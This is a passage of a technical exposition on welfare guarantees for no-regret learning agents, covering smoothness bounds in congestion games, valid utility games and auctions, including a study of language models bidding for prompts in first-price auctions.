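In Syrgkanis and colleagues' analysis, the learning rate that keeps the summed regret constant differs from the one that gives each agent its best individual guarantee, under which its total regret can still grow like n^(1/4). *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) removes this conflict by letting each agent vary its learning speed as it goes. Each agent's total regret then grows only like log n while the sum over agents stays constant, and regret against an adversary remains of order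 √n. The agents do not have to know one another's payoffs, and different agents may use different versions of the method. Agents that face a series of similar games can save further time by starting each game from what they learned in the last. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) includes a result on near-optimal welfare for that case.

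## Congestion and utility games, where the bound is exact

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, but smoothness proofs consider only one deviation per player, the switch to its strategy in the optimal outcome. For some games, considering other deviations as well shows that pure Nash equilibria are better than the smoothness bound guarantees. For congestion games and valid utility games, however, no argument can improve on that bound across the whole class.

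### Tight classes

Roughgarden calls a class of cost games tight if the best smoothness bound that holds for every game in the class is also the true worst case:

worst price of anarchy of pure Nash equilibria in the class = lowest λ/(1−μ) that holds for the whole class.

In a tight class, learning agents have the same worst case as agents at a pure Nash equilibrium. Agents that repeat a pure Nash equilibrium have no regret, so the worst case for learners is at least the left-hand side. The extension theorem bounds it above by the right-hand side, and the two sides are equal.

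Even when a class of games is tight, learners can do worse than players at a pure equilibrium in an individual game. In Roughgarden's congestion game with four players and six resources, the pure equilibria are optimal, but learners may incur 3/2 times the optimal cost. Tightness concerns what we can guarantee when we know what kind of costs the agents face but not how the resources are laid out.

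### Affine congestion games

In an affine congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route. A resource e with x users costs each of them aₑx + bₑ, where aₑ and bₑ are at least zero. The social cost is the sum of all players' costs.

To find λ and μ, let yₑ be the number of players on resource e in the optimal outcome o, and zₑ the number in the current outcome s. When players switch to o one at a time, yₑ of them try resource e, and each finds at most zₑ others there. Therefore

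Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Σₑ yₑ · (aₑ(zₑ + 1) + bₑ).

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, bound the right-hand side with an inequality that holds for all whole numbers y and z from zero upwards:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

To check it, we multiply by 3 and move everything to one side, which leaves 5y² − 3yz − 3y + z² ≥ 0 to prove. For y = 0, the left side is z². For y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is never negative when z is a whole number. For y ≥ 2, the left side is a quadratic in z with no real roots, so it is always positive.

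Multiply the inequality by aₑ, then add bₑyₑ on the left and the larger amount (5/3)bₑyₑ + (1/3)bₑzₑ on the right. Summing over the resources gives

Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3) · C(o) + (1/3) · C(s).

The game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

### Three agents that reach the bound

The inequality holds with equality only when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2, or when nobody uses the resource. A game that reaches 5/2 must therefore have one player on each used resource in the optimum and one or two in the equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found such a game.

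Suppose three agents, numbered 0, 1 and 2, run jobs on six servers, h₀, h₁, h₂, g₀, g₁ and g₂. Each agent using a server incurs a delay there equal to the number of agents using it. Agent i can run its job either on the two servers hᵢ and gᵢ or on the three servers gᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ₊₁, where the numbering wraps around so that 0 follows 2.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | h₀, g₀ | g₁, h₂, h₁ |
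| 1 | h₁, g₁ | g₂, h₀, h₂ |
| 2 | h₂, g₂ | g₀, h₁, h₀ |

If all three agents take their first choice, each has two servers to itself and a cost of 2, for a total of 6. If all take their second choice, each g server has one user and each h server has two, so every agent has a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, for a total of 15. If one agent then switched back to its first choice, it would be the third user of its h server and the second user of its g server, so its cost would be 3 + 2 = 5, the same as before. Everyone taking their second choice is therefore an equilibrium, and its total cost is 15/6 = 5/2 times the optimum.

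Every principal in this game would prefer the other outcome. That outcome is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched away from it on its own would raise its cost from 2 to 6. In the two-road example, the optimum was unstable. Whether learners would end up in the bad equilibrium depends on how they learn. But if they did, none of them would have any regret, so no guarantee based on low regret alone can be better than 5/2.

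The same pattern works with any larger number of agents, each with its own pair of servers. With only two agents, the worst ratio in affine games is 2. If agents add different amounts of load, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias report that the general bound rises from 2.5 to 2.618.

The bound is slightly lower when all N agents have the same options. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias prove that it is then exactly (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is about 1.86 for three agents and 2.29 for ten, and approaches 5/2 as N grows. Their proof compares an agent's cost only with its cost under fixed alternatives, so the bound also covers learners. Road network structure makes little difference either. *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* (Hao and Michini, 2023) shows that, when costs are polynomials in the load, the worst case is very close to the same whether or not all drivers share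 a start and a destination.

The bound of 5/2 applies to the total cost, and one principal's cost can grow by a much larger factor. In another of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's games, 91 agents each have ten resources of their own, and the cost of a resource to each user is again the number of agents using it. Agent 1 must use its own ten. Each of the other 90 can use its own ten, for a cost of 10, or just one of agent 1's. If all 90 use agent 1's resources, nine on each, their costs are still 10 each and none of them would gain by switching back. Agent 1's cost, however, rises from 10 to 100, because each of its ten resources now costs it 10. The total rises by only about 10%, from 910 to 1,000.

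### Congestion games with other costs

Roughgarden proves that for any set of nonnegative, nondecreasing cost functions, not only affine ones, the congestion games with costs from that set form a tight class. Smoothness therefore gives the best possible worst-case bound for each such class.

The proof finds the worst game by looking at what stops the bound from being lower. For a cost function c, smoothness requires

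y · c(z + 1) ≤ λ · y · c(y) + μ · z · c(z)

for every optimal load y and current load z. Each pair of loads gives one straight line in the plane of λ and μ, with the permitted values on one side. When c(x) = x and no resource has more than two users, only three of these conditions matter: λ ≥ 1, λ + μ ≥ 2 and λ + 4μ ≥ 3. The ratio λ/(1−μ) is lowest where the last two lines cross, at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

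The two crossing lines also correspond to the two kinds of resource in the worst game. The line λ + μ = 2 comes from resources with one user in both outcomes, like the g servers. The line λ + 4μ = 3 comes from resources with one user in the optimum and two in the equilibrium, like the h servers. With equal numbers of each, every agent is indifferent between its two choices. For other cost functions, Roughgarden usually builds the worst game the same way, from two groups of resources arranged in circles.

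Once we know the cost functions, then, we can calculate the guarantee without knowing the layout. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, do this with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. They obtained these values for games with 25 agents:

| Cost functions | λ | μ | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the load | 1.24 | 0.174 | 1.50 |
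| 1 + logarithm of the load | 1.523 | 0.17 | 1.835 |
| Affine | 5/3 | 1/3 | 2.5 |
| Quadratic | 6.05 | 0.368 | 9.58 |
| Cubic | 17.89 | 0.569 | 41.5 |

For polynomial costs of degree d, the bound grows like (d/ln d)ᵈ. It grows this fast because a second user doubles the cost of a resource when costs are linear but multiplies it by eight when they are cubic, so an agent that tries to return to its part of the optimum faces a much higher cost. For cubic costs the bound is 41.5, which is exact but too large to be of much practical use.

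The price of anarchy can be infinite when costs start at zero. Suppose each of the six servers is free for a single user but costs each user 1 once two or more share it, as with an online service that has a free quota. If all three agents take their first choice, nobody pays anything. If all take their second choice, each pays 2 for its two h servers, and would still pay 2 if it alone switched back to its first choice. The bad outcome is again an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is infinite because the best outcome costs nothing. Roughgarden proves that this can happen with any cost function that is zero up to some load and positive beyond it.

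The completeness theorem assumes that the agents' costs add up to the social cost. If they always add up to more, for example because agents pay tolls that a planner does not count as a loss, Chandan and colleagues prove that the smoothness bound is higher than the true price of anarchy. They propose a generalised condition. With Jᵢ for what agent i pays and C for the social cost, it requires

Σᵢ Jᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Jᵢ(s) + C(s) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s).

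When the agents have no regret, the first sum is on average at least as large as the second, so the average social cost is again at most λ/(1−μ) times the optimum. The condition can also be used when the agents' own costs add up to less than the social cost. If some λ and μ satisfy it, the resulting bound can therefore include harm to outsiders, such as people who breathe exhaust fumes.

### From a few agents to thousands

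The worst cases so far depend on each agent being large compared with the load on the servers. If we replace each of the three agents with a fleet of k agents that decide separately, and divide the cost of every server by k, each agent still has a cost of 5 when all take their second choice. But an agent that goes back to its first choice now has a cost of (2 + 1/k) + (1 + 1/k), or 3 + 2/k. With k = 2 that is 4, so the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium. In the limit of very large fleets, every equilibrium is optimal.

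More generally, when each agent is a negligible part of the traffic, the +1 disappears from the smoothness condition. For affine costs it is then enough that

yz ≤ y² + z²/4,

which is true because the difference between the two sides is (y − z/2)². So λ = 1, μ = 1/4, and the bound is 4/3. The two-road example reaches it, and Roughgarden notes that, under mild assumptions, two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst case for other cost functions too. For polynomials of degree d the value of μ is d/(d+1)^((d+1)/d), which gives bounds of about 1.63 for quadratic costs, 1.90 for cubic costs and 3.5 for degree 10. The growth is only of order d/ln d.

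*The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) shows how finite games approach these values. It fixes a network, lets n agents each control 1/n of the traffic, and compares an agent's real cost with the cost it would expect if it ignored its own effect on congestion. If the cost functions have bounded slope, the two differ by order 1/n. As long as the optimal cost per agent does not shrink to zero, the price of anarchy is at most the large-population bound plus an error of order 1/n.

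For affine costs, a short calculation shows what size of population this takes. Keep the +1 but use the inequality for tiny agents, which leaves an extra term aₑyₑ for each resource. If the optimum puts at least q agents on every resource it uses, each extra term is at most 1/q of aₑyₑ², so together they come to at most C(o)/q. The smoothness condition then holds for this optimum with λ = 1 + 1/q and μ = 1/4, and learners pay at most

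(4/3) · (1 + 1/q)

times the optimum. That is 2 for q = 2, about 1.47 for q = 10 and about 1.35 for q = 100.

As a deployment grows, the guarantee therefore depends on how many agents share each resource. If a company's customers go from running ten agents to running thousands, all on the same few services, the guarantee improves from 5/2 to nearly 4/3, provided each agent's share of the load shrinks accordingly. With cubic costs, it improves from 41.5 to nearly 1.9. But if the number of services grows with the number of agents, so that one or two agents use each service, the larger versions of the three-agent game still have a price of anarchy of 5/2. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) also cautions that the large-population model is accurate only if each agent's effect on congestion vanishes, which may take a very large number of agents. The agents must also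 decide separately, because a thousand cars that one operator steers as a block count as one large player.

An agent can also be small because it is rarely active. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, compare the two cases. If every agent's load shrinks, equilibrium traffic approaches that of the ordinary large-population game. If agents keep their full load but each takes part with a shrinking probability, the number of users on each resource stays random however many agents there are. That number approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, whose mean comes from a different large-population game with adjusted costs. An on-demand service with many occasional users looks more like this second case, so the 4/3 bound does not automatically apply to it.

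Learning is also more predictable in large populations. In *Routing Without Regret*, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) study agents that choose routes every day, each with a negligible effect on traffic. If the agents' regret vanishes and travel times increase with traffic at a bounded rate, traffic is close to an equilibrium on most days. When travel times are linear in traffic, the average travel time is at most 4/3 of the optimum plus a small error.

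The limit on the slope is necessary. Suppose one road has no delay until a third of the traffic uses it, when the delay jumps to 1, and another road does the same at two thirds. A split of exactly one third to two thirds causes no delay. But learning agents will tend to overshoot, first on one road and then on the other, so that each road has a delay of 1 on about half of the days. In hindsight, neither road is much better than the other, so the agents have little regret even though they keep facing delays they could have avoided.

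### Valid utility games

In a valid utility game, agents create value by covering things, such as neighbourhoods with shops or topics with sources of information. Each agent chooses a set of items, and welfare W(s) is the value V of all the items that at least one agent covers. V has diminishing returns, which means that an item adds less value when the agents already cover more. It also never falls when they cover more. The game is valid if two conditions hold in every outcome:

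- each agent's payoff is at least its contribution, meaning the amount by which welfare would fall without it;
- the payoffs add up to at most W(s).

The second condition allows other people to keep part of the value. For example, when firms choose where to open shops, customers gain too.

These conditions make the game (1, 1)-smooth. Let s be the current outcome, o the optimum and m the number of agents. Let Zᵢ be everything covered in s, plus everything agents 1 to i cover in o.

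1. If agent i switches to oᵢ alone, its payoff is at least its contribution, V(oᵢ ∪ s₋ᵢ) − V(s₋ᵢ).
2. That contribution is at least V(Zᵢ) − V(Zᵢ₋₁). The set Zᵢ₋₁ already includes everything in s₋ᵢ, so by diminishing returns oᵢ cannot add more to it.
3. Summed over all agents, these differences cancel except for the last and the first term, V(Zₘ) − V(Z₀). Since Zₘ includes all of o, and Z₀ is what s covers, this is at least W(o) − W(s).

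With λ = μ = 1, no-regret learners achieve at least λ/(1+μ) = 1/2 of the optimal welfare on average. Some valid utility games have no pure Nash equilibrium, so a guarantee for learners is more useful here than one for pure equilibria.

Two agents are enough for equilibrium welfare to fall to half the optimum. Suppose they gather news for rival clients from sources A and B, each worth 1. Agent 2 can read only A. Agent 1 can read either source and is faster, so if both read A, agent 1's client gets the whole value and agent 2's client gets nothing. This is an equilibrium, because agent 1 would get no more from B and agent 2 has no other source. Welfare is 1, although it would be 2 if agent 1 read B.

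Sharing the value equally would solve the problem for these two agents, because agent 1 would get only 1/2 from A and would move to B. It does not solve the problem for larger groups. For example, suppose ten agents can read a main source worth 10, and nine of them each have a niche source worth 1 that they could read instead. If all ten read the main source, each gets 1, and none gains by leaving. Welfare is then 10 out of a possible 19, or 53%. With more agents in the same arrangement, this percentage falls towards 50%.

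Roughgarden shows that adding agents improves the guarantee. With ℓ copies of every agent, learners achieve at least ℓ/(ℓ+1) of the best welfare the original agents could produce, which is two thirds with two copies of each and 10/11 with ten. No number of copies guarantees all of that welfare, because the copies may also crowd onto the main source. Similarly, in affine congestion games, the learners' total cost is at most that of a perfectly coordinated group with twice as many agents.

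When one designer controls all the agents, it can choose payoffs that satisfy the two conditions. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) studies how to choose good payoffs for problems of this kind, such as placing sensors, storing copies of data across a network and summarising data. Agents that serve separate principals take their payoffs from those principals, so the first condition can easily fail. Suppose an agent can either investigate a software flaw whose repair is worth 1 to everyone together but only 0.1 to its own principal, or do a private task worth 0.11 to its principal and nothing to anyone else. An individually aligned agent does the private task. Welfare is then 11% of the optimum, below one half, even though there is only one agent and it has no regret.

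## Auctions in which agents bid for their principals

An auction makes an agent pay for what it takes from others. If an item goes to an agent that values it little, either the price was high or an agent that valued it more missed a chance to win it cheaply. The missed chance adds to that agent's regret, and the high price adds to the seller's revenue, which is part of welfare. Smoothness proofs for auctions use this argument to derive a welfare guarantee for no-regret learning agents.

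### Smooth mechanisms

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, adapt smoothness to mechanisms, which are rules that turn the agents' actions into an allocation and payments. Let uᵢ(a) be agent i's value for what it receives minus what it pays, R(a) the revenue, and OPT the highest possible welfare. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if every agent i has an action aᵢ*, possibly a random one, such that for all current actions a

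Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · R(a).

The action aᵢ* may depend on everyone's values but not on the other agents' actions. The term with μ contains only the revenue, rather than the current welfare as in a smooth game. The current bids can therefore stop agents from getting their part of the optimum only if someone is paying a high price.

Suppose the agents have no regret. Each then gets at least what aᵢ* would have given it on average, and welfare is the sum of these payoffs plus revenue. Average welfare is therefore at least λ · OPT + (1 − μ) · R, where R is now the average revenue. If μ is at most 1, we can drop the last term. If μ is larger, we use the fact that agents who are free to stay out don't pay more than they gain on average, so revenue is at most welfare. In both cases

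average welfare ≥ λ/max(1, μ) · OPT.

This formula uses the values the agents act on, which may differ from the principals' true values if principals misstate them to their agents.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. In *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016) prove that welfare is at least half the optimum by considering what each agent would get if it switched to bidding half its value.

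- If the bid of v/2 wins, the agent's payoff is v/2, which is at least v/2 − p.
- If it loses, the payoff is 0. Some rival must then have bid at least v/2, so v/2 − p is at most 0.

If an agent with value v alone switches to bidding v/2, its payoff is at least v/2 − p whether it wins or loses, where p is the highest bid before the switch. For the agent with the highest value, this bound is OPT/2 − p. The other agents never lose money by bidding half their values, so the payoffs from these switches sum to at least OPT/2 − p. Since p is also the revenue, the auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth, and no-regret learners achieve at least half of the optimal welfare.

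A random bid gives a better bound. Syrgkanis and Tardos let the highest-value agent draw its bid x from the range 0 to (1 − 1/e)v with probability density 1/(v − x), while everyone else bids 0. A winning bid of x earns v − x, which cancels the density, so the expected payoff is the length of the part of the range above p. That length is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p, which gives λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1 and raises the guarantee to about 63%. It covers learners because an agent that doesn't regret any fixed bid doesn't regret a random mixture of them either.

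In a general smooth game, the error from imperfect learning depends on the sum of all agents' regrets. In a single first-price auction, it can be much smaller. If no agent bids above its value, no payoff is negative. Welfare is then at least the revenue plus the payoff of the highest-value agent, so only that agent's regret affects the bound. Suppose its value is 1, it chooses among 100 bids from 0 to 0.99, and it runs exponential weights for 10,000 rounds. Its expected regret is at most 0.043 per round, and restricting bids to whole hundredths adds at most 0.01 to the error. Average welfare is then at least 58% of the optimum, however many rivals there are.

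### All-pay and second-price auctions

In an all-pay auction, every agent pays its bid, including the losers. Suppose the agent with the highest value, v, bids an amount chosen uniformly at random between 0 and v, and let p be the highest competing bid. The agent pays v/2 on average and wins with probability at least 1 − p/v, so its expected payoff is at least (v − p) − v/2 = v/2 − p. Revenue is at least p, so the auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth and learners again achieve at least half of the optimal welfare.

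Syrgkanis and Tardos suggest all-pay auctions as a model of crowdsourcing contests, where everyone does the work and one entry wins. The welfare bound can be misleading here because it counts the losers' effort as revenue. If two agents both value a prize at 1, they are in equilibrium when each puts in a random amount of effort between 0 and 1. Their combined effort averages 1, which equals the value of the prize. Counting that effort as revenue gives full welfare, but if nobody has a use for it, the contest produces no net value on average.

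In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding its true value is always optimal for an agent, but low regret alone guarantees almost none of the optimal welfare. Suppose one agent values an item at 1 and always bids 0, while another values it at 0.01 and always bids 1. The second agent wins and pays nothing. The first would have to pay its full value to win, so neither agent has any regret, and welfare stays at 1% of the optimum.

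A welfare guarantee also requires that agents do not overbid, meaning that winning bids are on average no higher than the winners' values. If the highest-value agent switched to bidding its value v, its payoff would be at least v − p, where p is the current winning bid. Because agents have no regret, the current average welfare W is at least the average of v − p. The average of v is the optimal welfare OPT, and without overbidding the average of p is at most W. Hence W ≥ OPT − W, so W is at least half of OPT.

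The same bound applies to several second-price auctions held at once, where it is tight. Suppose two agents each need one of two servers, A and B. Agent 1 values A at 2 and B at 1, and agent 2 values them the other way round. Agent 1 bids 1 on B and nothing on A, and agent 2 bids 1 on A and nothing on B. Each wins its less valuable server for free and gets a payoff of 1. Winning its more valuable server would cost 1 and also give a payoff of 1, so neither agent has any regret. Welfare is 2 out of a possible 4.

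A principal can forbid its own agent to overbid, but the guarantee also depends on its rivals' agents not overbidding. Those agents have no reason to overbid in a single second-price auction, but Syrgkanis and Tardos point out that this no longer holds when agents bid in several auctions.

They also prove bounds for other mechanisms, including auctions for ranked advertising positions and a rule that divides network bandwidth in proportion to bids.

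| Mechanism | Guaranteed share of optimal welfare | Needs no overbidding |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 63% | No |
| All-pay auction | 50% | No |
| First-price position auction | 50% | No |
| Bandwidth in proportion to bids | 27% | No |
| Second-price auction | 50% | Yes |
| Second-price position auction | 25% | Yes |

### Bidding in many auctions at once

An agent that buys for its principal may bid in auctions run by several sellers who do not coordinate. The main result of Syrgkanis and Tardos is that if every auction is (λ, μ)-smooth and all of them run simultaneously, the whole market is smooth with the same constants. The result extends to agents with budgets if the benchmark caps each agent's value at its budget.

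The condition is that no principal's valuation has complements across auctions. More exactly, each principal must have a list of additive valuations, each of which gives every item a fixed value. The principal's value for any bundle must equal the highest total that any valuation on the list gives it. This covers principals who want only one item and those for whom extra items are worth less and less.

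The proof starts from the best overall allocation and uses, for each agent, the additive valuation that gives the agent's bundle in that allocation its full value. The agent deviates in every auction as if this valuation were its true one. Smoothness gives an inequality for each auction, and adding these up gives the inequality for the whole market. The agent's true value for whatever it wins is never below the additive value, so its real payoff is at least as high as the payoff calculated with the additive valuation.

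The guarantee for simultaneous first-price auctions is 63% of the maximum welfare, and no better guarantee is possible even for Nash equilibria. Roughgarden and colleagues describe two agents that each need one of two items, value either item at 1 and can bid on only one of them. In equilibrium each agent picks an item at random, so half the time they compete for the same item and the other goes unsold. Average welfare is therefore 1.5 out of a possible 2. With more agents and equally many items, average welfare falls towards 63% of the maximum.

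The welfare guarantee no longer holds when items in different auctions are complements. Suppose an agent needs both a flight and a hotel room, and each is worthless to its principal without the other. If it bids in separate auctions, it may pay for one and lose the other, so it may bid too cautiously to win either. Roughgarden and colleagues report that, when principals need many items together, equilibria of simultaneous first-price auctions may have less than 1% of the optimal welfare. Changing the payment rule doesn't solve this, because with unrestricted valuations no auction guarantees any constant share of the optimum unless the number of bids per agent grows exponentially with the number of items. But the condition that items not be complements applies only across auctions, so a seller that offers the flight and the room together can restore the guarantee if its auction is smooth for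 such buyers.

When auctions take place one after another and each principal needs only one item, μ rises by 1. For first-price auctions, this halves the guarantee to about 32%. In the proof, an agent acts as usual until the right auction arrives and then deviates, so its deviation depends on what it was already doing. Low external regret is therefore no longer enough. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove this bound for correlated equilibria, and low swap regret leads to these equilibria.

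Low regret is also harder to achieve when an agent bids in many auctions at once. With 100 possible bids in each of ten auctions, the agent has 10²⁰ combinations to choose from, far too many for the exponential weights algorithm to keep a weight for each.

### Values that change every round

So far, each agent has had the same value in every round. In an online market, the item changes from one auction to the next, and so do the agents' values. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends the guarantee to this case. In every round, each agent draws a new value from its own distribution, independently of the other agents, and sees its own value before it bids.

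An agent must now have low regret separately for each value. For example, its regret must be low over the rounds in which it values the item at 5, and also over those in which it values the item at 6. If every agent meets this condition, long-run average welfare is at least λ/max(1, μ) times the average optimum. The agents do not need to know the distributions.

The proof is difficult because an agent's part of the optimum depends on its rivals' values, which it can't see. When several items are for sale, for instance, the best one for the agent to aim at depends on what the others want. Hartline and colleagues solve this by comparing the agent's play with an imaginary deviation, in which it draws made-up values for its rivals from the true distributions and acts as if they were real. Because the values are independent, the agent's own value and the made-up ones together have the same distribution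 as the real values, so the smoothness inequality holds on average.

If values are correlated, this step fails. Roughgarden and colleagues cite smooth auctions with correlated values in which the loss grows without limit as the market grows. But the 63% guarantee for a single first-price auction holds for any correlation, because an agent can bid half its value without knowing anything about its rivals. This matters for AI agents because their values for a task are likely to rise and fall together with its difficulty.

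Hartline and colleagues prove that welfare is close to the guarantee with high probability after a certain number of rounds, but that number is very large and grows with the number of possible joint strategies. For two agents that each have two possible values, none above 1, and ten possible bids, the formula gives about 250 billion rounds to come within 0.1 of the guarantee with 95% probability. This is an upper bound, and real learners may need far fewer.

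### Bounds that do not cover learners

Better bounds exist for Bayes-Nash equilibria, in which each agent knows the distribution of its rivals' values and bids optimally given its own value. If all values are drawn independently from the same distribution, a first-price auction has only one such equilibrium, and it is fully efficient. For example, two agents whose values are uniform between 0 and 1 each bid half their value, so the agent with the higher value always wins.

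When the distributions differ, an agent that usually faces weak rivals bids further below its value and sometimes loses to one of them. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, prove that welfare is still at least 1 − 1/e² of the optimum, about 86.5%, if values are independent. Their proof transforms an arbitrary equilibrium step by step into worse ones until it reaches the worst one, without using smoothness. In that equilibrium, one agent with a fixed value of 1 faces a large crowd. Each member of the crowd has a negligible chance of winning, but one of them sometimes outbids the agent, even though none values the item above about 0.73.

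Learners can do worse than this, even in a single auction with fixed values. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) shows that every correlated equilibrium of such a first-price auction is fully efficient, with a price at least as high as the second-highest value. But in coarse correlated equilibria, the lowest possible welfare is 63% of the optimum if agents sometimes overbid and 81% if they never do.

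The price can fall even further than welfare. Suppose two agents both value an item at 1. They bid the same amount as each other, drawn at random each round, and each wins half the time. The bid is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e. Each agent then earns an average of 1/e, or about 0.37, per round. An agent that always bid x instead would win with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) and earn 1 − x per win, so it would still average 1/e. So neither agent has any external regret, but the average price is only 1 − 2/e, about 26% of the item's value. Feldman and colleagues prove that the average price is never a smaller share of the second-highest value than this. With more agents that all have the same value, the lowest possible share rises quickly, to 59% with three and 91% with five.

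The agents in this example have swap regret, because one of them could have won every round and earned about 0.74 by raising each of its bids very slightly. Agents with low swap regret would therefore reach nearly full efficiency when values are fixed, and the seller would receive at least about the second-highest value.

In the worst case without overbidding, the values are 1 and about 0.73. Both agents again bid the same random amount, but the agent with the higher value wins only 32% of the time. Fixed values are independent, so assuming independence doesn't exclude this case, and Jin and Lu's bound of 86.5% cannot hold for all learners with low external regret.

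### Agents that bid to answer prompts

Trivedi and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, analyse first-price auctions in which agents bid for prompts. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing that answer. Many models are close substitutes for one another, and Trivedi and colleagues show that this kind of competition raises the welfare guarantee above 63%.

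Suppose that at least two agents always value the prompt at a share α or more of the average highest value. Trivedi and colleagues call this a competitive floor and prove that welfare is then at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the optimum. In equilibrium, competition between the two agents keeps the winning bid at the floor or above it, so the market secures all the welfare up to the floor. A version of the random-bid argument secures 63% of the rest. With α = 0.5, the bound is 82%, and as α approaches 1 it approaches full efficiency.

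Real markets will sometimes have only one good model for an unusual prompt. The paper therefore also covers floors that m agents clear with probability 1 − ε. The bound then becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α · (1/e − S), where S = [ε^(m−1) · (m − (m−1)ε)]^(1/m),

as long as S is below 1/e. Otherwise it stays at 63%. If the agents reach 90% of the average highest value nine times out of ten, two of them are not enough to improve on 63%, but four raise the bound to 74% and sixteen to 84%.

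These results cover only Bayes-Nash equilibria, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that agents still learning to bid could do better or worse. In the auction with values of 1 and 0.73, learners can fall below the floor bound. The second agent always clears a floor of α = 0.73, so the bound is 90% of the optimal welfare, but agents without external regret can end up at 81%. The first step of the proof fails for learners because they can keep the price below what both would pay.

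A platform can provide a more reliable floor by entering a model of its own. In the version that Trivedi and colleagues analyse, it announces its model's value V₀ for each prompt and bids exactly that. Welfare is then at least

(1 − 1/e) + (1/e) · E[V₀]/E[V₍₁₎]

of the optimum, where V₍₁₎ is the highest value, including the platform's. The platform's model needs to be good only on average, not on every prompt. Although the paper proves this bound for equilibria, the argument also works for learners. The price cannot fall below V₀ whatever the agents do, and the rest of the proof compares each agent's play only with bids that depend on V₀ and its own value. It is enough that an agent has low regret for each combination of the two. The platform must bid honestly, however.

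Trivedi and colleagues tested their bounds on 110 of the 112 language models in EmbedLLM, a dataset of the models' scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of a correct answer, based on 16 similar prompts, minus a cost proportional to its size. The researchers sorted the prompts into 20 clusters, and each bidder knew a prompt's cluster and its own value for the prompt. A solver, rather than the language models, chose the bids. It computed approximate equilibria by repeatedly adjusting each bidder's strategy to the others'. The researchers used it to look for both a typical equilibrium and an adversarial one, in which each bidder considered the responses within 5% of its best payoff and chose the one that was worst for welfare.

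| Way of assigning prompts | Share of optimal welfare | Share in its worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random model | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The auction beat the fixed rules because a specialist could outbid the usual leader on prompts where the leader was weak. But the comparison favored the auction, because bidders knew their estimated values for each prompt, while the best rival rule used only the cluster. The floor bound for this market was 79.9%, well below the result but well above 63%.

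Welfare in smaller markets depended more on which models took part. Trivedi and colleagues compared groups of four models with nearly the same optimal welfare. In the adversarial equilibrium, a group of four similar general-purpose models lost 0.4% of optimal welfare, while a group with one strong general model and three weaker niche models lost 5.1%. The strong model's closest rival was usually far behind, so winners bid 29% below their values on average. Replacing one niche model with a second general model cut the loss to 0.8%.

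The simulations also tested whether a platform can raise welfare by entering its own model or by excluding weak ones. In markets with the strongest model, five random rivals and the platform's model, average welfare was already about 98%, so a weak platform model made little difference. A better one helped mainly in the worst markets. As the platform's model moved into the top half of the ranking, welfare at the bottom 0.1% of adversarial outcomes rose from 94% to 96%. Excluding weak models before the auction brought a similar small gain. But once the cutoff passed about 70% of the cluster leader's average value, the filter began to remove the best model for some prompts. When only the leader could bid, welfare fell to about 91%.

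## Games where the bound is loose or says nothing

A poor guarantee can mean three things. The agents may end up with little of the value they could have had. They may do reasonably well, even though a smoothness proof cannot establish it. Or the ratio may be a bad measure of the loss, because it depends on where zero is set on the cost scale.

### A dilemma in which good learners do badly

Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 1 if both cooperate, and both get a small amount ε if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 + ε and the other gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by ε and raises the other agent's by 1.

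Defecting is better by exactly ε in every round, whatever the other agent does. An agent that cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds has a regret of qε, because it would have earned that much more by always defecting. As its regret goes to zero, so does q. Average welfare is

2ε + (1 − ε)(q₁ + q₂),

which falls to 2ε, although the agents could have had 2. With ε = 0.01 they end up with 1% of the optimum.

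Better learning makes this outcome worse. Two agents that always cooperate have a regret of only 0.01 per round, which would count as good learning in most settings. They cooperate in less than a tenth of the rounds only if their regret is below 0.001.

Smoothness gives the right answer here. When both agents defect, an agent that switches alone to cooperation gets 0, so the condition requires 0 ≥ 2λ − 2εμ, or λ ≤ εμ. The guarantee λ/(1+μ) is therefore always below ε, but with λ = εμ it approaches ε as μ grows. No other proof can do better, because no-regret agents get only ε each.

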